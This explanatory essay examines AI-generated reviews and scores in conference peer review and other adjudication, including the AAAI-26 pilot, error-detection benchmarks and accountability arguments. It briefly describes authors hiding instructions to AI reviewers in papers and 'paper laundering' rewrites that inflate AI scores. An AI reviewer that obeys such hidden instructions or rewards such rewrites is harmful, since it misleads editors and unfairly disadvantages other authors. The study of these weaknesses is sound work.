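# Keeping people as the final decision-makers when AI informs peer review and other adjudication

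## How AI material enters a decision

Adjudication means deciding a particular case on its merits under a standard. Judges, benefits officers, insurance assessors, grant panels and journal editors all do it. The final decision-maker is the person who has the authority to settle the outcome and must be able to explain it and answer for it. Since large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) came into wide use after 2022, AI reports have begun to reach these people. An AI report is any AI-written assessment of a case, such as a review, a summary, a score or a list of faults. These reports are usually advisory on paper, so the decision-maker may use, test or ignore them, but in practice they can settle a case without anyone having chosen to let them.

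Much of the recent field evidence on how AI material enters a decision comes from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication.

### One paper, from submission to decision

In computer science, conferences publish full papers, and an acceptance can count for as much as a journal article. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the review process at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 submissions. Several reviewers read each paper, write an assessment, score it from 1 to 6 and recommend an outcome. The authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of that paper, runs the discussion and writes a meta-review, which synthesizes the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair supervises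 a group of area chairs, takes up borderline papers and tries to keep decisions consistent. ICML's four program chairs make the final decisions.

In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) split reviewing into verification (does the evidence support the claims?), gatekeeping (is the paper good enough for this venue?) and improvement (what should the authors fix?). Only gatekeeping is adjudication in the strict sense, but it relies on verification, and an AI-written objection usually looks like verification.

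Reviewers only recommend an outcome, and formally so do area chairs, but four program chairs cannot read 24,000 papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) counted 13,763 accept-or-reject decisions that year, based on 76,139 reviews. At ICLR, senior area chairs discuss and decide the borderline papers and consult the program chairs on the hardest ones, so the last person to weigh an ordinary paper's merits is probably the area chair. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, told its area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgment in synthesising reviews "largely determines our program". The chain is shorter at a journal, where a handling editor picks the reviewers, reads their reports, and either decides or recommends a decision to a chief editor.

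Decision processes in courts, benefits agencies and insurers have much the same parts. In court, the parties file claims and evidence, a clerk may prepare a memo on the file, and a judge applies the law and gives a judgment that a higher court can often review. In a benefits agency, a caseworker checks an application and its evidence against statutory criteria and writes to the claimant, who can usually appeal. An insurer's claims handler compares a claim with the policy, sometimes with the help of a medical or engineering opinion, and pays or sends a refusal. Each process has a standard, a case, a party who bears the result, and reasons that party can read and contest. Each also has people who prepare the file for someone else, and an AI summary or score fits easily into that work. The stakes differ a good deal. Rejected authors can send their paper to another venue, while someone who loses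 a disability benefit generally cannot apply to another agency.

### Three arrangements

AI can stand in three relations to the outcome of a case:

- AI advises and a person decides. An editor with an AI report on the screen still has to write a decision, and until that happens the paper waits.
- AI decides and a person can intervene. An agency's software suspends a payment, say, and the suspension stands unless a caseworker reverses it.
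- AI decides alone. An insurer lets software settle small claims from end to end, and nobody looks at a claim before the result goes out, though someone may hear a complaint afterwards.

A quick way to tell whether an AI is advising or deciding is to ask what happens to a case if the person in the process does nothing. The AI is advising if the case waits for that person, and deciding if its result takes effect anyway, whatever that person's job title.

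People who promote AI in peer review often ask only that it have an advisory role. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who has tested AI feedback on some 20,000 reviews, argues in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI should support and inform, people must make the final editorial decisions, and scientists must stay accountable for how they combine AI and human feedback. He adds that this could change as AI improves. AAAI, a general AI conference, put labelled AI reviews beside human ones in its 2026 pilot. Few people object to the principle, but a formally advisory process can stop being advisory in practice when the decision-makers are busy.

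### How advice becomes an unacknowledged basis

Suppose a reviewer with several reviews due on Friday uploads one of the papers to a chatbot and asks for the paper's weaknesses. The chatbot's list includes the objection that the paper lacks a comparison with the strongest existing method, although the comparison is in an appendix. The reviewer finds the objection plausible, rewords it a little and pastes it into the review, where it is presented as the reviewer's own opinion.

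The area chair has four reviews to reconcile and writes in the meta-review that reviewers raised concerns about missing comparisons. The meta-review doesn't show that only one reviewer made the point, or that it came from a chatbot, which the area chair never knew. The program chairs confirm the recommendation, and the decision letter gives the missing comparison as the reason for rejection. The conference has rejected the paper because of a chatbot's guess, and nobody involved opened the appendix to check it.

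By then the objection is an unacknowledged basis, meaning AI material that determines a decision the record presents as a person's own judgment. Ordinary procedure does little to interrupt this process. ICLR's 2025 guide for area chairs asked for a meta-review summarising the reviews and discussion, "optionally" with the area chair's own view of the paper, so an area chair could meet the requirement by only summarising. That rule is sensible as long as someone below the area chair has read the paper.

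If two reviewers put the same paper through the same model, both may report the same missing comparison, and this will look like independent agreement to the area chair. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI assistance made people's ideas and outputs more alike, but did not measure the effect on reviews.

An objection that came from AI does not by itself spoil a decision. If the area chair had opened the paper and found the comparison missing, the objection would have become the area chair's own reason. Human reviewers often make bad objections too, but an area chair can ask them what they meant, while a reviewer who pasted the point from an AI may have nothing to add. Akhil Bhardwaj, of the University of Bath School of Management, argued similarly in Times Higher Education that once an editor relies on an AI score or a reviewer pastes in an auto-drafted report, it becomes hard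 to say where human responsibility ends, and easy for everyone involved to disclaim it. The result is an unowned judgment, an evaluation shaped by AI that no person or institution is ready to explain and defend.

Automation bias makes the objection more likely to influence the decision. This well-known bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it omits. The reviewer who doesn't open the appendix makes the first error. The second is easier to overlook, since someone who works down the chatbot's list may never notice a broken proof that the list leaves out.

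Anchoring occurs when an assessment seen first pulls a later judgment toward it. A colleague's low score can anchor a reviewer just as well as an AI's verdict can. A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before the paper may check every objection carefully and still end up closer to that verdict than they would have alone. One ICML reviewer told Kim and colleagues that the LLM may sometimes have led the reviewer to change their final judgment.

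Nominal sign-off is formal human approval given without real examination of the case. It is a practice, while the other two are habits of mind, and even unbiased people will do it if they have enough files and too little time. When approval comes by default, an arrangement in which AI advises and a person decides has become one in which AI decides and a person can intervene.

Workload makes this more likely. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026. In 2026, each of the 1,728 area chairs had about 14 papers, which a conscientious person can examine over a three-month review period. Each program chair had roughly 6,000, so most of their approvals have to be nominal. That is tolerable if someone lower in the hierarchy examined the paper, but in the example above nobody checked the one point that decided the outcome.

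### How many reviewers use AI

The largest survey of reviewers' AI use comes from the publisher Frontiers, which surveyed 1,645 active researchers worldwide in May and June 2025. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (Frontiers, 2025) reported that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. Frontiers runs its own AI tools in peer review and used the result to argue for wider adoption, so the survey question is worth checking. It asked how often people use AI tools when reviewing, so the 53% includes occasional users, and Frontiers acknowledges in its white paper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025), that regular use remains limited. According to *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a summary from NISO, a standards body for publishing and libraries, the most common use was writing the report, at 59%, followed by summarising the article,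 at 29%. The share of researchers using AI in peer review ranged from 31% in North America to 77% in China.

Other surveys found lower or similar shares. IOP Publishing (2025) found that 32% of the physical scientists it surveyed had used generative AI as reviewers. Most often they wrote the review themselves and used AI to improve the grammar and flow. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘polarised’ over use of AI in peer review* gives figures for the riskier uses in the same survey: 13% had asked AI to summarise the article under review, and 2% had uploaded a whole manuscript so that a chatbot could write the review. 57% of IOP's respondents said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report on one of their papers.

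*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 120 reviewers, most of them senior and European. Seventy used no LLM when reviewing, 11 had one summarise the paper, four had it list the key issues and one had it draft the full review. The newest and most detailed numbers come from Kim and colleagues' July 2026 survey of ICML reviewers, in which 662 of 1,311 (50.5%) had used an LLM.

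That average combines two very different rates. ICML assigned each reviewer one of two rules, either a complete ban on LLMs or permission to use them only for understanding papers and polishing text. Reported LLM use was 22.5% under the ban and 91.5% under the limited permission. Most reviewers had stated a preference beforehand, so the gap partly reflects which reviewers were placed under each rule. Still, a percentage of "reviewers who use AI" is hard to interpret without knowing which rule they worked under.

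Knowing that reviewers used an LLM is even less informative without knowing what they used it for. Of all the ICML reviewers who used LLMs, 73.8% had one edit or polish their own text, which need not affect the substance of a decision. But among reviewers with the limited permission, 24.2% used an LLM to brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases, and 14.8% used one to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. ICML prohibited both uses. These are the uses that produce a pasted objection like the one in the example.

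Area chairs use LLMs nearly as much. Of the 160 who answered, 75 (46.9%) had used one for their duties, and among the 72 who described what they did, 45.8% had it synthesise the reviewers' views. So LLMs may already be doing some of the summarising in which sources drop out. It is unclear whether the area chairs were breaking a rule, because Kim and colleagues write that they received no specific guidance on LLMs, but ICML's instructions to area chairs ruled out any use of generative AI in their work.

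All these are self-reports from volunteers. The ICML sample over-represents reviewers who won the conference's top award and leaves out reviewers the organisers caught breaking the ban, so true use could well be higher. Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 83.7% said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. On each question, about one in six did not make that claim, even though the survey was anonymous and they had good reason to make it.

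Some evidence suggests that all this use has not changed overall outcomes much. Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, in which ICML moved 1,686 papers from the permissive rule to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. It accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and the average scores were almost identical. This is evidence against a large, systematic push towards acceptance or rejection, but it is weaker evidence about individual papers. The trial compared rules rather than AI use, and reviewers in both groups used LLMs. ICML could also have accepted similar shares of each group while rejecting different papers for different reasons. Human committees already vary a great deal. Dougherty and Kiesler recall a NeurIPS experiment in which separate committees reached inconsistent decisions on 43 of 166 papers. With that much variation, a few dozen rejections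 based on a pasted objection would not be visible in the totals. Finding them would require tracing the reasons in individual decision letters back to the person or LLM that first raised them, which the trial did not attempt.

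## Judging what AI reviews can be relied on for

One common reason for leaving decisions to people is that AI is too unreliable to make them. As a claim about reviewing in general, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support it. AI systems find many errors that human reviewers miss, and authors often rate AI reviews above human ones. But the same systems are much worse at judging how much a paper matters, and authors can push up their scores cheaply. So it makes more sense to ask about reliability task by task, and Dougherty and Kiesler's split of reviewing into verification, improvement and gatekeeping is a convenient place to start. (Even a perfectly reliable AI would leave open whether somebody should have to answer for the decision, which is a separate argument.)

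### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large field test of AI reviews. Between August and November 2025, the AAAI conference gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. Senior reviewers and area chairs could use all of these reviews to decide which papers went on to a second phase, where more people reviewed them and the authors could reply. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase had no chance to reply, so a mistaken AI objection could count against a paper without anyone contesting it.

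The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It produced all the reviews in under a day for less than $1 a paper, with computing credits that OpenAI donated. Simply asking a chatbot for a review tends to give poor results, so the team split the work into five stages:

- Story: whether the paper states a real problem and a gap in earlier work, and whether its evidence supports its main claim.
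- Presentation: whether a researcher could follow the text easily.
- Evaluations: whether the baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics are adequate. The model could run code here.
- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables hold up, again with the option of running code.
- Significance: how the paper compares with related work, which the model looked up on the web. Its instructions were to disregard preprints.

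The model then drafted a review from the results of all five stages, compared the draft with the paper, and revised it. A second model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Because o4-mini didn't have the papers, it couldn't check whether a review was right. Chatbots are known to invent references, but in a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, the team's checks found only one real mistake, a paper cited to the wrong venue.

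AAAI invited authors, reviewers, senior reviewers and area chairs to rate individual reviews. It received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews. Respondents marked their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews had better average ratings than human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest lead was for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), followed by raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). AI reviews were rated worse than human ones for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and making wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

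So the AI reviews seem to have found more errors and also made more. This trade-off is good for authors, because they know their paper and can usually recognise a wrong objection at once. It is worse for an area chair with a dozen papers, who would have to open each one to tell which objections are right. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and area chairs did.

The committee's answers also suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. Among respondents, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In the 320 usable written comments, the most frequent complaint about the pilot was that AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Commenters also often complained about nitpicking and excessive length.

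Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. These self-reports are weak evidence that the AI stayed advisory, because people often don't know what influenced them. A 13.8% share also isn't small at this scale. If it applied to just one reader of each paper, the AI review would have changed about 3,200 readings, for better or worse.

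The survey has other limits. Respondents were volunteers and knew which reviews were AI-written, the team that built the system also evaluated it, and only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs. More importantly, every paper got an AI review, so AAAI had no comparison group for testing whether the reviews improved decisions.

### Finding errors

Opinions about reviews only indirectly measure whether the reviews catch mistakes. To measure this directly, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 insert flaws, such as a missing baseline or a misreading of the data, one at a time into 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, producing 783 altered papers. They generated reviews of each altered paper with the full system and with a single prompt that asked for a review. A model then judged whether each review had explicitly identified the flaw.

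| Type of flaw | Altered papers | Found by single prompt | Found by full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The single-prompt column is more relevant for a reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot. The gap between the columns comes from how the team organised the work, so any claim that GPT-5 can or can't review papers is a claim about a particular set-up.

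Two things other than poor judgment partly explain the low figure for significance. First, the dedicated significance stage identified 53.2% of these flaws, more than the final review did, so some were lost when the system condensed its findings. Second, the test items were doubtful. Two people who checked a sample of 35 inserted flaws agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should raise, but these included only three of the seven significance flaws. Because skipping a trivial alteration is not a serious failure, the benchmark alone doesn't prove that GPT-5 judged significance badly, although written complaints from AAAI's participants are also evidence that it did.

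Other tests with planted errors give very different detection rates. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what the paper should contain. This probably matters even more outside peer review, since a benefits claim can depend on a medical letter that nobody put in the file.

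*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 AI review systems, using AI models to judge which planted errors each review had caught. It checked those judgments against a human annotator's on one astrophysics paper. The AI judges put the detection rate at 34.8%, and the annotator put it at 31.1%. One paper is very little evidence, but the similar results are mildly reassuring about the many studies that use AI to evaluate AI, including AAAI's.

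GeekWeek's Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 models the papers from a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers had found 27% of the flaws planted in clinical-trial reports, such as faulty randomisation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. Detection reached 99% in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026, which is useful because the models could have seen discussions of the 2008 experiment in training.

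Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, and many may have stopped once they found one that justified rejection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, called the gap between the reviewers and the LLM somewhat unfair because an LLM doesn't stop looking. But reviewers who stop early miss errors, so continuing to look is an advantage when the goal is to find them. The comparison is unfair only if it is taken to show that the reviewers couldn't have found the rest.

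The AI systems' overall detection rates in these tests range from 30% to 99%, and newer models explain only part of the spread. Clinical trials have detailed reporting standards, so a flaw in one is often a departure from a known checklist, but a flaw in the argument of a psychology or astrophysics paper may not be. To estimate how many errors an AI review will catch, an organiser therefore needs detection rates for a particular field and kind of error.

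Area chairs most need to know how often an AI objection is wrong, but the studies offer much less evidence on this. Neither AAAI's benchmark nor Litvak's measured false alarms, and without that measure, a system that objects to everything would score perfectly on planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did measure them, but found its AI judges less reliable on false alarms than on detection, and didn't check those verdicts against a person's. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 35% for AI tools that look for errors in papers. An AI objection is therefore a good reason to open the paper, but it doesn't justify rejection before somebody has checked.

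### Writing a better review

The boldest claims for AI reviews are about improving papers. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review papers before they are submitted to a journal. They expected to find good reasons to keep using people. According to Times Higher Education, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026 and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the pairs using rapidPeer's criteria and chose the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas, from methods to theory and framing.

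The human part of this evidence is small. Three editors and ten pairs give at most 30 judgments, so 87% is about 26 of them. The AI-judged part is much larger, but models may favour text written by models. Using a GPT model to judge a Claude model's reviews removes the most direct form of self-preference, though the GPT model could still favour the style that chatbots share.

Musgrave, a political scientist, raised a more damaging objection in his newsletter. By his account, the judges didn't have the papers, so they could compare how the reviews read but couldn't check whether the criticisms were true. Such a judge would credit the reviewer in the earlier example with a specific and serious point, even though the supposedly missing comparison was in the appendix. Musgrave also complained that King and Worthington had run no placebo test to separate form from substance, and that their rubric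 rewarded completeness, whereas the best human reviewers pick out the few points that should decide the outcome. He thought they had generalised too far from a small sample when they wrote that AI review now "dominates" human review.

He does see some value in AI reviewing, though. He produced part of his critique by giving the paper to Claude Opus 5.5, and he found the process fairly satisfactory. He accepts that a model reads the last page and the table captions as closely as the opening. He thinks AI reviewing helps human judgment but can't replace it.

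AAAI's survey makes up for some of the Harvard study's weaknesses because its respondents knew the papers, although they also knew which reviews came from AI. Both studies found that people like AI reviews. AAAI's respondents could also notice when a review was wrong, and they reported more errors in the AI reviews.

Length may account for part of the preference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted a median of 36 separate concerns in reviews by a GPT model and 11 in human reviews. On ICLR papers, the GPT reviews covered 52% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. For *Nature Communications* papers, the figures were 33% and 14%. After adjustment for length, the GPT and human reviews had roughly equal coverage. The model therefore covers more of people's concerns largely because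 it raises more points, which the reader has to sort.

The AI reviews also proposed an action for nearly every weakness, while human reviewers did so for 69%, and they more often asked for extra experiments where human reviewers asked for clarification. An author can ignore a suggested experiment that isn't worth running, but may have to spend months on it if an area chair makes it a condition of acceptance.

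King and Worthington are probably right that AI reviews already give better feedback on a draft than typical human reviews do. But their results don't show that AI reviews are a sound basis for a decision, and they don't propose to let AI decide. The reform they consider most realistic is for some journals to drop routine human reviews. An editor would judge a dossier containing the paper, an AI review and the author's response, and would call in a human reviewer when necessary. The decision would depend much more on the editor, who might be the only person to have read the paper before deciding on it.

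### Scoring and ranking papers

AI does worst at gatekeeping. In an interview with Stanford HAI, James Zou similarly sees AI as useful for finding errors and gaps but limited in judging the relative significance of research. The most detailed evidence on AI scores comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), an ICML position paper that argues against letting current AI systems produce reviews at all.

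They used reviews from ICLR 2026, where detection software had classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers that had at least one such review and at least one human review, they asked which average score better predicted whether ICLR accepted the paper. Their measure was the AUC, or area under the curve, which has a simple interpretation. Pick one accepted paper and one rejected paper at random. The AUC is the probability that the accepted paper has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

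AUC = P(accepted score > rejected score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Scores that carry no information get 0.5, and scores that separate the two groups perfectly get 1. The average human score reached 0.822, which means it put a pair with one member from each group in the right order about 82 times in 100. The average score from AI-generated reviews reached 0.710, or about 71 times in 100.

That gap probably overstates the difference in judgment. Only about a fifth of the reviews were AI-generated, so the human average for each paper was usually based on more reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise. The people who submitted AI-written reviews may also have chosen some of the scores themselves.

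Using acceptance as the yardstick favors human scores, because area chairs see those scores and base their decisions partly on them. The scores are therefore bound to predict decisions fairly well. A committee can also misjudge a paper. Committees often disagree with one another, as the NeurIPS experiment mentioned earlier showed, and Baumann and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and the citations that accepted papers later received. An AI that disagreed with the committee could in principle be the better judge. The AUC result shows that AI scores are a poor substitute for human scores in reproducing current decisions, but it doesn't show which scores track quality.

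Baumann and colleagues also generated new AI reviews for 60 ICLR papers, and these give less reason to think that AI reviews pick up something people miss. The AI scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and much more strongly with one another (0.49). GPT reviewers gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude reviewers gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from people, even though the models were instructed to keep "incredibly high standards". A conference that used these scores with its existing acceptance threshold would accept far too many papers.

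Calibration can fix some of this. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites work by Jiang and Ng on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a system calibrated on ICLR 2025 reviews. Its scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. This is an achievement, but the standard is modest because two reviewers of the same paper often disagree. A system that has learned from past human scores will also tend to reproduce the tastes behind them.

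### Shared mistakes and rewritten papers

Peer review uses several people partly so that one person's blind spot doesn't decide the outcome. This works only if their mistakes are reasonably independent. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If all three rely on the same model and it misses the same flaws each time, the chance that they all miss it stays close to 30%, and the area chair still sees three favourable reviews.

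Baumann and colleagues measured how alike AI reviews are. They used software to convert each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then scored the similarity of two reviews as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is at most 1. For reviews of the same paper, the average similarity was 0.811 among people and 0.882 among AI reviewers. Across different papers, it was 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. The models also reused stock questions. For example, "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

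The effect was much smaller in the real ICLR reviews, where average similarity across papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The experiment used one fixed prompt, which partly explains its larger effect. The measure also reflects wording, so two reviews could score as similar while making different criticisms. Still, the gap in the experiment grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, which contain the criticism.

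Litvak found that the pooled systems caught 93 errors while the best one caught 71, which fits with this. Different systems miss partly different errors, so a second one catches some that the first missed. Running the same model again, or letting four reviewers choose the same chatbot, should add much less.

King told Times Higher Education that AI reviewing carries less risk of bias than human reviewing. Baumann and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that human biases vary between reviewers and partly cancel out, while a bias in a widely used model affects every paper in the same direction. They add that nobody can show AI is less biased without a true measure of a paper's quality. That goes a little too far, because an organiser can test for affiliation bias, a preference for authors from prestigious institutions, by changing only the affiliation on a paper and seeing whether the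 score moves. AAAI's organisers couldn't test for this in their pilot because the papers were anonymous, though they found several that revealed their authors. An editor whose journal shows reviewers the authors' names would do well to remove them before an AI sees the paper.

AI scores are also easy to raise. In a process they call paper laundering, Baumann and colleagues gave a model the text of a paper and its AI review, asked for a rewrite that would score better, and submitted the result to AI reviewers again. They used 60 papers, four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (those two and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale without any new experiments, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper. The rewrites mostly added hedging and emphasis, and the more substantial changes were mostly interpretations that the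 results didn't support.

Clearer writing arguably deserves a better score, so some of the 0.45-point rise may be justified. The rise is also modest compared with the two-point gaps between ICLR's rating levels. But it would matter for papers near the threshold, and the rewrite raised scores from all three models, whereas an author who wins over one human reviewer with smoother prose can't count on winning over the next. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own output. Some authors also hide instructions to AI reviewers in the text of their papers, which most conferences forbid.

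### What to rely on, and for how long

For verification, the evidence supports using AI to search for errors alongside human reviewers. Its findings are most useful when someone can confirm them quickly, for example by rerunning a calculation or looking for the allegedly missing comparison. The evidence doesn't support treating a clean AI review as proof that a paper is sound, especially when the problem might be an omission. For improvement, AI reviews are already good enough to give to authors, who can easily discard the bad advice. For gatekeeping, the case against relying on AI scores is strong for general-purpose models with a simple prompt. It's weaker for calibrated systems, though none of this evidence shows that they judge novelty or importance well. AAAI's decision to leave out scores and recommendations therefore looks sensible.

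These conclusions date quickly. AAAI generated its reviews with GPT-5 in the second half of 2025. About a year later, Claude Opus 5.5 was finding nearly all the planted flaws in clinical-trial papers, and Musgrave was using a stronger model than the ones whose reviews he was criticising. The two sets of flaws were too different to calculate a rate of progress, but a policy that bars AI from checking statistics because of a 2024 result is probably out of date.

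Some weaknesses of AI reviews may remain even as error rates fall. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the newer GPT-5.4 was the most effective rewriter, so better models help authors who want to game the scores as well as conferences that want to prevent gaming. Reviewers who all use the best available model will also still share its blind spots, however few it has.

Anyone who runs a review process should therefore record which model and prompt they tested before allowing a given use of AI, and test again when either changes. Testing on a few dozen past cases with known flaws from the organiser's own field would be more informative than relying on a published average. The test should also include sound cases, to count the AI's mistaken objections.

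## Choosing which judgments a person must answer for

One argument for leaving a decision to a person is that AI makes too many mistakes. Its strength depends on the task and the model, and it has already lost much of its force for finding errors in papers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), legal scholars who want to keep human judgment in the courts, expected the claim that people catch errors machines miss to "wear thin" as technology improved. A second argument is that somebody should have to answer for the decision, and making a model more accurate doesn't make anyone answerable.

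Whoever writes the rules should record the reason for each one. If a journal bars AI from recommending decisions because AI misjudges significance, it should drop the rule once a test shows that AI judges significance well. If the journal has the rule because it thinks it owes authors an answer from a person, no test result is a reason to drop it.

### What an accurate AI would still lack

Suppose a conference had an AI whose accept-or-reject decisions were as good as the best committee's. If the conference let the AI decide, authors could still have no one to explain a decision, no one to persuade, no one to correct it and no one to bear its consequences.

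The idea of an unowned judgment, introduced earlier, mostly concerns whether someone can explain the judgment. The term comes from Ye's *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026). Ye thinks that asking whether a reviewer used AI, or disclosed it, misses the problem. By Ye's standard, a reviewer owns an AI's objection if they have assessed it and could defend it. Even a complete log of prompts would show only where the objection came from, not whether the reviewer had adopted it.

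As a remedy, Ye proposes ownership checkpoints, which are points in a process where a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. In peer review, Ye suggests placing them at the assessment of novelty, the identification of weaknesses and the final recommendation. The proposal comes from a short position paper that reports no trial of it.

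An AI can write an explanation, often a clearer one than a tired area chair would. Huq (2020) adds in *A Right to a Human Decision* that human minds are opaque too, and that an ordinary defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. So a human explanation is probably valuable because it commits the person who gives it, since its value can't come from a better view of how the decision was made. If an area chair rejects one paper for lacking a proof and accepts a similar one the next day, the authors can point this out, and the area chair has to find a real difference or admit a mistake. A chatbot asked the same question will produce more text, but it has no reputation or job that depends on the answer.

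Ye's definition allows an institution to be the owner. A benefits agency can publish the rule its software applies, defend the result before a tribunal and pay for the mistakes. It then answers for the software's decisions, even if no official looked at a particular claim. Accountability therefore doesn't always require a person for each case, but it does when the institution can't defend the outcome by pointing to a rule. Telling a claimant that their income was above the limit is a complete answer, but a researcher told that their paper was not significant enough can still ask who thought so and why.

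Persuasion matters because the affected party often knows something the file doesn't contain. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. In 2020 the typical machine in this debate was a classifier with fixed inputs, so an applicant couldn't tell it anything else. A current LLM can read her letter. That weakens this argument for a human decision, although reading the letter is only useful if good arguments affect the LLM's decision more than bad ones do. The AI reviewers that raised their scores for reworded papers give reason to doubt this, but that is a reliability problem and could go away.

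Sometimes a party accepts that the rule is against them and asks for an exception. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it and it can't be the basis of a right. Both points can be true, and an agency designing a process can decide whether it wants exceptions without establishing a right to mercy. If it does want them, someone with the authority to grant them should be able to say why one applicant got one and another didn't.

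*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process (the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure in American law), in addition to regulation of whole systems. An AI could rerun a contested case, but that won't help if the mistake is in data or instructions that every case shares. Somebody has to recognise the pattern, change the system and go back to the affected people who never complained. A right to contest therefore needs a person with authority over the system as well as the case.

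That leaves bearing the consequences, which is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main argument. They say that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions, so that the decider and the subject could in principle swap places. They call this role-reversibility, and their central example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. By this standard, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants. Peer review fits this condition closely, since reviewers are usually authors too.

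In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. The disagreement is about whether reversibility has value in itself. If it is only a means to better decisions, an AI that makes such decisions removes the need for it, but if it expresses equality between citizens, no improvement in AI will replace it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply seems right for routine cases, since few claimants would turn down a quick and correct calculation just because the software could never be in their position, but it is less convincing for prison sentences.

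### How good the human alternative is

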